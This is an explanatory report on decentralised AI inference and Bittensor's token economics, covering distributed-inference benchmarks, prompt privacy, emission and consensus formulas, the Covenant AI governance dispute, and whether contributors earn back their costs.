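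Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, tested batching with a system called BloomBee. They split a model with 30 billion weights across GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada, and ran 32 requests together. BloomBee generated 108 tokens a second, or 3.4 per request, while Petals generated 89 a second in total on the same machines.

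Slow connections reduced the system's speed surprisingly little. In a separate test on three RTX 5090 cards, the system generated 104 text tokens a second over data-centre links without its optimisations. With them, it generated 67 tokens a second over links more than 2,000 times slower, at 20 megabits per second. One reason is that the computing was also slow. A step took about 300 milliseconds even in the data centre, although the cards' memory is fast enough for about 40 milliseconds. Better software would therefore speed up the data centre much more than the scattered machines.

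Splitting a model into fewer, larger slices reduces the number of network links between machines. On home Wi-Fi, the open-source project mesh-llm generated 68 text tokens a second with a small model on one computer, 21 with the model split between two, and 12 or 13 with three. Chen and colleagues went from three cards to two by moving the KV cache into ordinary memory. At a rent of $0.56 per card per hour and with 20-megabit links, this cut the cost from about $12 per million text tokens to under $7.

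It also helps to keep the slices near each other. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) places all the layers of each copy within one region and sends each request along the fastest available chain. In a test running Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on seven consumer graphics cards, it completed 0.40 requests a second under one heavy load, compared with 0.11 for an earlier system. But the cards were in data centres with an average delay of only 10 milliseconds, which makes this an easier test than a network of homes.

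Speculative decoding produces more text per trip. A small model guesses the next few text tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a formula for the saving in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*. If computing takes c per token and the links take d per trip, writing k tokens normally takes k × (c + d). If the large model accepts all k guesses, it takes k × c + d. With 50 milliseconds of computing per token, the seven links above and four accepted guesses, the time falls from 1.6 seconds to 0.55 seconds.

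Song and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 2.59 times, though on small models and fast data-centre links. Their method also accepts some guessed words that the large model would have rejected, if those words seem unimportant. That could make it harder to prove that a provider ran the promised model.

### A frontier-size model in six states

In June 2026 a developer called leyten reported in *Shard* that they had run GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion weights, across GPUs in six US states. Six workstation cards held slices of the model, and a seventh ran the coordinator and the small guessing model. The links had delays of between 22 and 75 milliseconds.

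| Change | Text tokens per second |
|---|---|
| One text token per trip | 1.87 |
| A small model guesses several at once | 1.99 |
| The last machine replies directly to the coordinator | 2.94 |
| Several groups of guesses travel at the same time | 16.6 |
| The small model runs 3.8 times faster | About 30 |

The starting speed of 1.87 text tokens a second fits the delay calculation. Results at first travelled back through every machine, making 12 hops in all, so each hop took about 45 milliseconds, including the computing. Most of the later gain came from overlapping the trips, with the coordinator sending new guesses before it received the large model's acceptance or rejection of the old ones.

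Shard also ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on three RTX 4090 gaming cards. Moving the coordinator closer to the other machines cut the time for a full trip from 174 to 102 milliseconds and raised the speed from 28.8 to about 40 text tokens a second.

Thirty text tokens a second is fast enough for a chat, but leyten measured it with one user and with the model always picking its most likely next text token, which makes that token easier to guess. Other people have run GLM-5.2 on machines in one place, with different number formats. The forum post *GLM-5.2 (unpruned) @ 200K context on 4× DGX Spark* reports 27 text tokens a second for one user, and 52.5 in total for four users, on four linked desktop machines. On eight rented B200 chips, abhishek.it's *Running GLM-5.2 5× faster than vLLM* (2026) reports about 480 a second, five times the speed of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. vLLM's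 *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) reports about 25 a second per user before tuning, on 24 newer chips with long prompts of 16,000 text tokens.

A network serving many people over home connections could not simply copy Shard's use of speculative decoding, because each guess sends extra data over every link, and batching multiplies that data. Chen and colleagues found that speculative decoding raised total output by 12.5 per cent over data-centre links and by 1 per cent at 500 megabits per second. At 250 megabits per second it lowered output from 95 to 75 tokens a second, so BloomBee switches it off on slow links.

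Speed also conflicts with keeping the weights secret, because Pluralis's transforms protect a model best when the network cuts it into many slices. With 50-millisecond links, a trip through thirty slices would take 1.5 seconds, while a trip through four would take 0.2 seconds but give much weaker protection.

### Prices and volume in the marketplaces

Chutes is a Bittensor subnet on which miners run whole open-weight models. Customers pay for what they use or subscribe for $3 to $20 a month, according to Own Your Mind, and miners are paid from the subnet's emissions. The design adds little delay because no answer has to travel between machines while the model is writing it.

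Chutes claims to be 85 per cent cheaper than centralised cloud providers. BlockEden.xyz (2026) cites an independent analysis which found that, without token emissions, Chutes would cost 1.6 to 3.5 times as much as those providers. On these figures, if a centralised provider charged $1, Chutes would charge 15 cents for work costing $1.60 to $3.50, and emissions would cover more than 90 per cent of that cost.

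Own Your Mind reports a March 2026 estimate by the research firm Pine Analytics that Chutes earned $1.3 million to $2.4 million a year from outside customers and received 22 to 40 times as much in emissions. Some emissions go to a subnet's validators and owner, so not all of this money paid for computing. Even so, the low price is weak evidence about whether scattered machines are cheaper to run.

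Chutes has started charging more. It said heavy users had caused losses of up to hundreds of thousands of dollars a month on its subscriptions, so it moved them to pay-per-use pricing. It also ended its last large subsidy programmes in early March, and revenue per million text tokens rose 37.7 per cent from 1 February.

Chutes's supply of cheap chips has also shrunk. TAO Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes’ Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens* reports that Chutes once processed about 160 billion text tokens in a day, when emissions could secure H200 machines for about $0.77 an hour. That market has largely disappeared. Rents for the older H100 rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026, according to BitTorrent (2026). BitTorrent, which launched a rival network called BTTInferGrid in June 2026, argues that idle GPUs can absorb the daily peaks in demand. But higher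 rents give owners a reason to rent their GPUs to others, and miners paid in tokens have another reason to leave when the token's price falls.

Marketplace volume is growing, but more slowly than the wider market. Seven cryptocurrency-industry inference providers processed a combined 226 billion text tokens a day in October 2026, 7.5 times their January level, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many competing providers, handled 137 trillion tokens a week in early September, 20 times its level at the start of the year. Relative to OpenRouter's volume, the seven providers' volume therefore fell from about 3 per cent to just over 1 per cent. Their share of the world's AI traffic is smaller still, because OpenRouter handles only part of it.

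Future volume may be harder to interpret. A proposal called Gamma, presented at a Bittensor conference in September, would have let subnets spend part of their emissions on computing and inference from other subnets (Newsfile, 2026). Providers would get more work, but the increase would not be evidence of demand from outside the network.

### Who can read the prompts

Anyone who runs a whole model on an ordinary machine can read every prompt sent to it. Secure hardware can prevent this by decrypting prompts only inside a sealed area of the chip. TAO Daily reports that Chutes had moved to this kind of private inference by March 2026.

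It is still unclear whether secure hardware prevents leaks. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which sells only inference on secure hardware (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). Providers of this kind carry at most 0.5 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic, so one of the three disconnections is more than their share, though three cases are too few to show a pattern. Customers of conventional providers also risk leaks.

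Splitting a model between machines can still expose the user's text. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a system in which the user's own graphics card runs the first and last layers and a rented machine runs the rest. The rented machine could recover about 59 per cent of the text tokens from the activations alone when the user kept two layers, and about 35 per cent when the user kept eight. The system generated 8 to 9 tokens a second over a link with 80 milliseconds of latency.

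Those recovery rates are for a remote machine that doesn't have the user's layers, but anyone can download the layers of a public model. A network that hid its weights would come closer to that condition, but its users would need part of the model to run the first layers themselves. Shard encrypts the data sent between machines, but each machine must decrypt the data to process it, and leyten calls this leak the project's main open problem.

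### Machines that come and go

If a marketplace provider fails, the network can send the request to another provider with a complete copy of the model, but a model split across machines stops if any slice is missing. In the Pluralis-8B run, each contributor's machine left about once every four days on average. At that rate, a chain of six machines would break about 1.5 times a day, interrupting roughly one in 500 two-minute answers.

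Replacing the lost slice would cause a longer delay. A sixth of GLM-5.2 is about 62 gigabytes at four bits per weight, which takes 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits per second. Without spare copies, the network would be unavailable for about 25 minutes a day, even if a replacement machine joined at once. Tong and colleagues' software can route new requests around a missing machine, but only if another machine holds a copy of its slice. Shard still lacks fault tolerance and can't yet connect through most home routers.

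### Work that suits scattered machines

A sliced model is best suited to large jobs without deadlines, such as summarising an archive, generating practice data for training, or testing a model on thousands of questions. At BloomBee's speed of 108 text tokens a second, a job of 10 million tokens would take about 26 hours. Renting three cards at $0.56 an hour each would cost about $43, or $4.30 per million tokens, which is expensive for an old model with 30 billion weights. TAO Daily's *From $0 to $6M, Chutes Achieves Explosive Revenue Growth* put Chutes' revenue at about $6 million a year in October 2025. If Chutes handled as many tokens every day as on its busiest day, that would be 10 cents per million. However, that volume includes prompt tokens, which are cheaper to process, and emissions covered most of the cost.

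People who already own the cards and would otherwise leave them idle need only count the cost of electricity. If three cards drew 1.5 kilowatts and electricity cost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would be about 60 cents per million text tokens. Even these owners would do better to run whole copies of any model that fits on one machine, as the nodes in INTELLECT-2 did, because requests would then avoid the internet links between machines.

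For chat and coding assistants, where people wait for each reply, a marketplace of whole copies of the model is more practical. It can match a centralised provider's speed with the same chips and software, but once token emissions fall it has to compete on ordinary costs. A sliced model makes sense for interactive use mainly when users cannot get the model any other way, or care more about having no single provider than about speed and price.

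## Paying and governing with tokens

Chutes could sell its answers below cost because Bittensor paid its miners in newly issued tokens. The rules for dividing those tokens determine which work earns money on the network, so whoever can change the rules has power over everybody's pay.

### From the ledger to one miner

Bittensor adds a block to its ledger every 12 seconds, and each block creates new TAO. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, a block created 1 TAO until December 2025 and now creates 0.5, which makes 3,600 TAO a day. At $290 per TAO, a typical price in April 2026, that is about $1 million a day. The rules cap the total at 21 million TAO and halve the rate again once 15.75 million exist. About 11.2 million existed in August 2026, so at the present rate the next halving would come around the start of 2030. Weiss (2025) reported a projection of late 2029.

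The network pays miners and other participants in new alpha, their subnet's own token, rather than in this TAO. Each subnet has a pool that holds both tokens. Anyone can swap one for the other there, and the balance between the two sets the price of alpha. The network puts the new TAO into these pools, where participants can sell their alpha.

The network first works out each subnet's share of the day's TAO from the price of its alpha:

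s = p × (1 − b) ÷ (the sum of p × (1 − b) over all subnets)

Here p is the price, averaged over time so that a brief spike has little effect, and b is the fraction of miner pay that the subnet withheld by directing it to its owner's keys. A subnet that withheld half of its miners' pay therefore counts at half its price.

A second formula then shrinks the small shares:

g = 1 ÷ (1 + (θ ÷ s)³)

The network multiplies each subnet's share by g, then scales the results to total 100 per cent. The threshold θ is normally the 32nd-largest share, about 0.8 per cent in Bittensor's example. Before the scaling, a subnet at the threshold keeps half its share, one at twice the threshold keeps 89 per cent, and one at half the threshold keeps 11 per cent.

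Neither formula measures the work. Investors are supposed to measure it, since they lose money if they buy the alpha of a useless subnet. But they may also buy because they expect others to, and the price depends partly on the TAO that the network adds in response to the price.

The table tracks one day's tokens in Targon, a Bittensor subnet that supplies computing for AI, using Bittensor's figures from a snapshot of the network in August 2026. The last row adds a hypothetical miner who earns 1 per cent of the miners' pay.

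| Step | Amount in one day |
|---|---|
| New TAO for the whole network | 3,600 TAO |
| Targon's share, about 7.5% | 271 TAO, of which 58 go into the pool and 214 buy alpha |
| New alpha for Targon's participants | 7,200 alpha, worth about 408 TAO |
| Subnet owner, 18% | 1,296 alpha |
| Validators and their backers, 35.2% | 2,534 alpha |
| People who stake TAO on the whole network, 5.8% | 418 alpha |
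| Miners, 41% | 2,952 alpha |
| One miner with 1% of the miners' pay | 29.5 alpha, worth about 1.7 TAO or $480 |

The network spent 214 TAO buying alpha that day, but the participants' alpha was worth 408 TAO. If they had sold all of it, other buyers would have had to spend about 194 TAO to keep the price steady.

The 418 alpha went to people who stake TAO on subnet 0, known as root, instead of backing a particular subnet. Root held about 5.4 million TAO in the snapshot, nearly half of all TAO.

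The split of 18 per cent for the owner and 41 per cent each for miners and validators is now only a default. According to Bittensor's *Releases*, owners have been able to change it once a week since October 2026. They can take up to 33 per cent, but must leave miners at least 33 per cent and may give validators no more than 50 per cent.

### How scores turn into pay

Validators test the miners and send in scores, normally every 72 minutes. A validator's influence depends on its stake, including tokens that other holders have placed behind it:

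stake weight = alpha staked in the subnet + 0.18 × TAO staked on root

Only the 128 participants with the most stake may score, and the network ignores anyone below a minimum of 1,000. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, and cuts any higher score down to that level. It then multiplies each validator's score by its stake, adds up the results, and pays the miners in proportion. Bittensor calls this Yuma Consensus and gives an example with three validators:

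| | Stake | Miner 1 | Miner 2 | Miner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator A's scores | 40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Validator B's scores | 35 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Validator C's scores | 25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Highest score that half the stake supports | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of miners' pay | | 26.1% | 41.0% | 32.8% |

Validator A gave miner 1 a score of 0.60, perhaps because A secretly runs that miner. Validators with the other 60 per cent of the stake gave the miner 0.20 or less, so the network cut A's score to 0.20. This reduced miner 1's share of the pay from 33.5 to 26.1 per cent.

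The protection fails completely once one validator holds half the stake. If A had 51 per cent, gave its own miner a score of 1 and gave everyone else 0, A's miner would receive all of the miners' pay, however well the others had worked, because only A's scores would have the backing of half the stake. If A had 49 per cent and the other validators agreed on honest scores, the network would cut A's score for its own miner to match theirs. A's zeros would still lower the other miners' pay, so if A's miner deserved 20 per cent of the total, it would get about 33 per cent.

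Validators earn money through bonds, which reflect each validator's stake and the scores it has given each miner. By default, a bond consists of 90 per cent of its previous value and 10 per cent of the latest scores. A validator's pay is the sum of its bonds, each multiplied by that miner's share of the pay. This rewards validators who steadily support miners that the others also rate highly. But a validator can also earn well by copying the others' scores without testing any miners. To discourage this, validators can submit encrypted scores that the network decrypts later.

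### What the payments rewarded in practice

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) measured how pay and stake were distributed, using 6.7 million daily records of 121,567 Bittensor wallets in 64 subnets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. Both work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company.

The table uses the Gini coefficient, which would be 1 if one wallet had everything.

| | Stake | Rewards |
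|---|---|---|
| Average Gini, all wallets in a subnet | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Average Gini, miners only | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Average Gini, validators only | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Share of the richest 1% of wallets, median subnet | 90% | 24% |

Miners' pay was much more equal than validators'. Lui and Sun also measured how concentrated the stake was by adding up the squares of the wallets' shares, an index that competition authorities use. The median subnet scored 0.089, equivalent to about 11 wallets holding equal stakes. Stake was less concentrated in subnets with more wallets and in older subnets, though concentration stopped falling with age after about six months.

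To find out what the network paid for, Lui and Sun compared each wallet's rewards with its stake and with a measure of performance. A correlation of 1 means two things rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no such relationship.

| Correlation | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and reward | About 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
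| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | About 0 |

They conclude that the network mostly rewarded stake rather than quality. For validators, this is by design, because the formula multiplies by stake.

The result for miners is harder to interpret because a miner's own stake does not appear in the formula for its pay. Higher pay may instead have led to higher stake, if miners who earned more left more of their earnings staked.

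The measure of performance is also poor. Lui and Sun measured miners' performance by trust, which in effect shows how little of a miner's score the network cut. A miner whom every validator rated equally badly could have had perfect trust and almost no pay. Bittensor no longer calculates trust. The study clearly shows that stake was concentrated, but it gives only weak evidence about whether good work earned more.

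The study also estimates how few wallets could control a subnet. In more than half of the subnets, under 1 per cent of the wallets held 51 per cent of the stake. In medium-sized subnets, the figure was 1 to 2 per cent, or about 10 to 20 wallets out of 1,000. These percentages can mislead, because a thousand new miners with almost no stake would lower them without making the subnet easier to control. One person may also own several wallets.

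Lui and Sun compare this with a majority attack on Bitcoin, in which miners with most of the computing power can rewrite recent payments. In Bittensor, holders of most of one subnet's stake would control which miners in the subnet get paid, but they could not rewrite recent payments, because the Rao Foundation's computers write the ledger.

Bittensor introduced the subnet tokens the day after the study's data end. Until then, the 64 largest validators on root had decided how much each subnet received. Lui and Sun expected the change to affect concentration and called for new measurements.

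In the Targon snapshot, all the TAO staked on root carried about 14 per cent of the weight, so control of a mature subnet now depends mainly on who holds its alpha. Anyone can buy alpha, which could spread control. But the subnet's owner receives 18 per cent of the new alpha by default, and an owner who keeps it becomes a large holder.

Bittensor has changed how it divides emissions among subnets several times since. From November 2025, each subnet's share depended on how much TAO investors had recently moved in, minus what they had taken out, according to Bittensor's *Emission* (2026). TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet* explains that someone with several subnets could exploit this by putting money into one, taking it out, moving it to the next and returning once the withdrawal no longer affected the average of recent flows. In June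 2026 Bittensor went back to using prices, and in July it added the formula that shrinks small shares.

### Who can change the rules

Three key holders, known as the Triumvirate, can change Bittensor's software. Before an upgrade, an automated system tests and builds the code and gives a first approval. Rao Foundation's *Runtime 452 (proposed)* describes the second step, in which the Triumvirate approves the upgrade and it takes effect.

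In documentation from December 2024, Bittensor described a second body, the Senate, which had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals by a majority. Bittensor said each member was a validator controlling more than 2 per cent of all stake, so there could never have been more than 49 members. Ordinary holders were represented by the validator they had staked with. Bittensor has since deleted the Senate from its software, so holders no longer have even this indirect vote.

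Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out a replacement:

1. One of up to 20 approved proposers suggests a change.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to vote, and two of the three must agree.
3. A group of up to 32 reviews the change, made up of the owners of the 16 subnets with the highest prices and the 16 largest stakers on root.
4. If 75 per cent of the reviewers vote for the change, it takes effect at once. If 51 per cent vote against, it fails. Otherwise it takes effect when the delay ends, after two days at most.

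The reviewers could block changes but not initiate them. With all 32 seats filled, blocking a change would take 17 no votes within two days, so not voting would in effect count as a yes. The Triumvirate would keep its veto over everything, including proposals to replace its own members. The plan would still restrain the key holders more than they are restrained today, because outsiders could block their changes.

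In May 2026 Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, said that the new system would arrive that summer and that the Opentensor Foundation would dissolve itself, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. The system had not arrived by 3 August, and Bittensor's list of upgrades from then until October does not include it.

### Covenant AI's departure

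By spring 2026 Covenant AI ran three subnets on Bittensor. Templar trained models, Basilica supplied computing, and Grail handled later training such as reinforcement learning. Templar's Covenant-72B model drew praise from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and helped raise the price of TAO by 90 per cent in March.

Late on 9 April, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. He wrote that the network only appeared to have distributed governance, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). Dare said that Steeves controlled the Triumvirate and made changes whenever he liked. He said he could no longer raise money or hire people on a network where one man could undermine the company.

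Steeves answered the next day. The table sets Dare's accusations beside his replies, which The Block reported, and adds what outsiders can check.

| Dare's accusation | Steeves's reply | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended payments to Covenant AI's subnets | He could not suspend them. He sold some of his alpha because the subnets were not running and were burning nearly all their miners' pay | The ledger records both his sales and the burning |
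| He used large, visible sales to put pressure on the company | He sold less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams | The ledger shows the size and time of sales, but not the motive |
| He took away Dare's control of community channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the ability | These events took place on a private chat service |
| He declared Covenant AI's infrastructure obsolete | He did not know what this meant | Very little |
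| He controls the three key holders | No reply | Bittensor's documentation confirms that the three keys exist, but not who directs their holders |

Both men may be right about payments. The rule in force that April based each subnet's share on money flowing in and out, so any sale by a large investor lowered that share.

It is less clear how much he sold. The owner of another subnet, known as Fish, said Steeves sold about 5 per cent of his tokens in the three subnets, according to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026). The two men may have used different totals. Fish also said that Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail, handed them to Dare and given him 2,000 TAO as a Christmas bonus.

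The claim about the key holders got some support on the day of the announcement, when a new website called Tao Papers published what it described as internal documents and ledger analysis. According to Unchained (2026), the site's main claim was that 38 of Bittensor's 41 upgrades since 2023 had come from computers that Steeves controlled, and that the other signers had approved them within minutes. The ledger records which keys signed and when, but not who owned the computers or whether the other signers had examined the code beforehand. Quick approval is normal for people who work together, but it suggests the second signature provided little independent checking.

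Dare damaged his case with many holders by selling Covenant AI's alpha within hours of the announcement, for about 37,200 TAO, then worth over $10 million. TAO Daily, a news site that covers Bittensor, reported that many in the community saw this as a planned exit at investors' expense. The sale does not show whether he had lost faith in the network or only wanted the money.

TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours, and later to about $262, a total drop of 22 per cent. Dare's sales directly pushed down the alpha of his three subnets. His wallet still held the TAO when people found it, so TAO itself probably fell mostly because other holders lost confidence. Estimates put the loss across all subnet tokens at more than $300 million.

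The documents show that three employees of one foundation could rewrite the rules and that token holders had no vote, which confirms Dare's general charge. His charge that Steeves personally commanded the other two employees is plausible but unproven.

### The new ownership rule

Covenant AI kept the owner's keys to its subnets after it left, so it could still collect the owner's 18 per cent. Steeves told a community call that Bittensor's software had no way to take the keys back, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade. Here Are His Answers*. He proposed letting holders replace an owner by locking up their alpha, starting with Covenant AI's three subnets. Bittensor had planned to let holders elect owners when it introduced subnet tokens in 2025, but had delayed this to give owners more control.

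Arbos (2026), in *The V431 Upgrade*, describes the first working version, from July. The amended rule is in Bittensor's *Conviction locks*. A holder locks alpha in support of a particular key, usually a validator's, and the key slowly gains "conviction":

conviction = locked alpha × (1 − e^(−t/43)), with t in days

This version of the formula applies to a lock that the holder keeps in place. Once a subnet is a year old, a challenger becomes its owner if their key has more conviction than any other and more than 18 per cent of the eligible alpha, which excludes tokens that the network owns or has burned.

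Bittensor gives the example of a hypothetical subnet with 6 million eligible alpha, so the threshold is 1.08 million. A validator who locks 1.2 million passes the threshold after about 100 days, and everybody can see the lock during that time. The owner's locks count in full immediately, so the owner, who has locked 250,000, can stop the validator by locking at least another 950,000 before the validator passes the threshold. An owner without that much alpha would have to buy it.

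The July version added up everyone's conviction and required only 10 per cent, so a small challenger could win with the help of unrelated locks, including the owner's. In August a correction to the accounting accidentally lowered the cost of a takeover, and Bittensor raised the threshold to 18 per cent on a single key. The new rule took effect on 14 August, according to Taostats' *Runtime 447 (release v447)* (2026).

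The most recent ledger evidence on how hard subnets are to control comes from Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026), which calculated the cost of a takeover in each of the 88 subnets that were old enough. The median was 3,915 TAO, about $1.1 million at $290 per TAO. Five subnets would cost less than 1,000 TAO. In 21 others, no buyer could get enough alpha from the pool in a single purchase at any price. The owner's own key had the most conviction in all 88.

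Some people on the community call feared that a rich attacker would take control of a subnet to ruin it. Steeves answered that an attacker's tokens would be locked while everyone else could sell, so the attacker would lose the most. Validators could also refuse to cooperate. His argument is reasonable for attackers who want a profit, but a competitor might accept the loss.

The rule also gives large holders more power. Steeves said he was a top holder of Templar's alpha, would lock all of it, and would hand the subnet to a team of its miners. Dare had accused him of having too much influence over Covenant AI's subnets, and the rule gave him a formal way to help choose Covenant AI's successor.

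In May, a few weeks after Steeves said that he could not suspend payments, Bittensor added an operation that can. TAO Daily's *Bittensor's New Inference Layer Landed this Week* reports that it stops new TAO from going to a chosen subnet, which keeps its token and its pool. Steeves presented it as a temporary tool against subnets that take money without doing useful work. The addition supports his narrow defence that he lacked this power, since there would otherwise have been little need to add it. But it also shows how quickly the key holders could create it.

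### What other networks have tried

Most blockchain projects that hold votes give each token one vote, as companies do with ordinary shares. Token votes are easier to capture than company votes because voters don't have to reveal who they are, tokens change hands within seconds, and a winning proposal can move money automatically before a court could intervene.

Few token holders vote, so a minority can win. In July 2024 a group of token holders in Compound, a lending network, proposed moving about $24 million of the network's tokens into an investment scheme linked to the group. They won by roughly 682,000 votes to 634,000, although 10 million tokens existed. The group dropped the plan after negotiating with other holders.

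Another weakness is that whoever holds tokens for others may be able to vote with them. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a blogging network whose token holders elect the operators of its ledger. The operators froze the company's tokens. Several exchanges then used their customers' deposits to vote in new operators who favoured Sun. Much of the community copied the network without his tokens and carried on under the name Hive.

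Borrowing is the quickest way to gain control of a project governed by token votes. In April 2022 somebody borrowed about $1 billion for the length of a single transaction, used it to obtain more than two-thirds of the votes in a project called Beanstalk, and approved a proposal that emptied its funds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. Projects can prevent this kind of attack by counting only tokens that people held before the vote began. Bittensor's 43-day formula would also prevent it.

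Longer locks are meant to give votes to people who care about the future. Since 2020, Curve, a digital currency exchange, has given full voting power only to people who lock their tokens for four years. These votes determine which pools receive new tokens, so other projects wanted the votes. A service called Convex persuaded holders to lock their tokens through it and came to control about half of the votes, and projects began openly paying for votes. The locks kept out short-term buyers but created a market in votes. Critics of Bittensor's rule similarly worried that someone could bribe holders to remove an owner, according to TAO Daily's *What Const Said About Conviction in Yesterday's Novelty Search*. Steeves replied that a long lock makes a sudden takeover impossible. That is true, but a buyer willing to wait could still take over.

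Other remedies directly reduce the power of large holders. Lui and Sun simulated capping the stake that counts for each Bittensor wallet at the level of the 88th percentile wallet. The share of wallets needed for a majority in the median subnet rose from 1 or 2 per cent to about 20 per cent. But they assumed that holders would not react, and a large holder could avoid the cap by splitting its stake among many wallets.

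Quadratic voting, in which votes rise with the square root of the tokens held, also lets people gain votes by splitting their tokens across wallets. Someone with 10,000 tokens in one wallet gets 100 votes. Spread evenly over 100 wallets, the same tokens give 10 votes per wallet, or 1,000 in total. Gitcoin, which uses a similar formula to top up donations to software projects, has had to develop identity checks to keep out fake donors.

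If a network can identify people, it can give each of them one vote. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, created a second chamber on this principle to distribute grants, and in early 2024 its members divided 30 million tokens among about 500 projects. But at first, Optimism's foundation largely decided who qualified for membership.

A right to leave with a share of the funds protects minorities without any of these checks. Nouns, a group that sells one digital artwork a day and gives each buyer a vote over its funds, added such a right in 2023. The owners of more than half of the artworks soon left with about $27 million. Many were traders who had bought artworks for less than the share they could withdraw, so the right was expensive for those who wanted to continue.

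This right would be harder for an AI project to offer, because it spends its money on a model that can't be divided. A group that leaves can copy the model if its weights are public, but otherwise the network would have to buy out the group's share in cash.

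## Measuring whether contributors get value back

A contributor paid in tokens can make money from a network that has no customers, as long as somebody keeps buying the tokens. Comparing what outside customers paid with what the newly issued tokens were worth over the same period shows who is paying contributors. A network can create tokens for almost nothing, but each new one reduces the share that every existing token represents.

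Some payments can be mistaken for outside income. Registration fees come from participants competing for the emissions. A buyback, in which a network buys its own tokens, counts as outside income only if customers supplied the money. A subnet that buys computing from another may be paying with tokens it received as emissions.

A contributor's own return is:

return = tokens received × price when sold − cost of computing

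### A worked example

Suppose a network has 1,000 contributors, who each rent chips for $80 a day. The network issues 100,000 tokens a day and shares them equally. Customers pay it $8,000 a day, and it uses all of it to buy back and destroy tokens. Over 30 days, each contributor receives 3,000 tokens and spends $2,400 on chips.

| Price when sold | Value of the tokens | Contributor's return |
|---|---|---|
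| $1.50 | $4,500 | $2,100 |
| $1.00 | $3,000 | $600 |
| $0.80 | $2,400 | 0 |
| $0.50 | $1,500 | −$900 |

If the price was $1 when the tokens arrived, the contributor earned $600 by supplying chips. Holding the tokens until the price reached $1.50 brought in another $1,500, but anyone who bought the same number of tokens at $1 could have made that gain.

At $1 per token, the day's new tokens are worth $100,000, and customer payments cover 8 per cent of that. If contributors sell all the new tokens, other buyers must spend $92,000 a day to keep the price steady. If 365 million tokens already exist, the supply grows by 10 per cent a year, or 9.2 per cent after the buyback. Someone who owns 1 per cent of the tokens and does nothing will own about 0.92 per cent a year later.

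If the token's price halves, each contributor loses $30 a day, and some leave. Once 375 have left, the remaining 625 break even, because each gets 160 tokens a day, worth $80. If the token became worthless and the network paid the customers' $8,000 directly to contributors, it could keep only 100 of them at $80 a day each.

### What Bittensor's customers pay

*Bittensor and TAO* puts Bittensor's emissions at about $323 million a year, at a price of $246 per TAO. Estimates of its income vary widely, partly because they count different things (Pine Analytics, *Peeling back the layers of Bittensor's valuation*, 2026; Gaspar, *State of Bittensor*, 2026; TAO Daily, *Bittensor’s AI Compute Subnets Collectively Reach $20M ARR*; BlockEden.xyz, *Bittensor Just Earned $43M in Real AI Revenue*, 2026).

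| Source | Annual income | What it counts | Share of $323 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine Analytics | $3–15 million | Payments by outside customers | 1–5% |
| Gaspar | $17 million | Fees for registering subnets and making transactions | 5% |
| TAO Daily | $20 million | Income of the subnets that sell computing | 6% |
| BlockEden.xyz | $43 million | Fees from users of all the subnets' services | 13% |

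Gaspar's figure fails the test because the fees come from Bittensor's own participants. The two highest figures may also include some payments between participants, since TAO Daily reports that teams on other subnets, such as Ridges and Score, buy their inference from Chutes and Targon. The top of Pine Analytics' range also depends heavily on Targon's $10.4 million, an unaudited figure from its own team in September 2025.

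Outsiders can't settle the question from the ledger, which records every payment of new tokens but not customers' requests. For example, Pine Analytics divided about $52 million of annual emissions by 101 billion text tokens a day and calculated that, without its subsidy, Chutes would have to charge $1.41 per million text tokens, more than centralised rivals charge. However, only the miners pay for chips, and their default share of the emissions works out at about $0.58 per million, within the range that Pine Analytics found at centralised providers. But Own Your Mind put Chutes's volume at only 6.8 billion text tokens a day by April 2026, which would raise the miners' share alone to more than $8 per million.

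Targon does much better than Chutes on the test. In August 2026 the alpha it issued was worth about $43 million a year at $290 per TAO. Targon's income of $10.4 million would cover roughly a quarter of that, compared with 3 to 5 per cent at Chutes, assuming the income has not changed since 2025 and comes entirely from outside Bittensor. A Targon miner with 1 per cent of the miners' pay received about $480 a day, enough to rent ten H100s at $2 an hour. If the miner rented ten and the token's price halved, the miner would lose $240 a day.

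Large sellers may also get less than the quoted price. Gaspar found only four subnets where a $1 million trade would move the pool's price by 2 per cent or less.

### Who received Bittensor's tokens

Under the default split, miners would receive about $132 million of the $323 million, validators and their backers another $132 million, and subnet owners $58 million. In practice, miners got less, because 67 of the 128 subnets were withholding at least 99 per cent of miners' pay on 16 April 2026.

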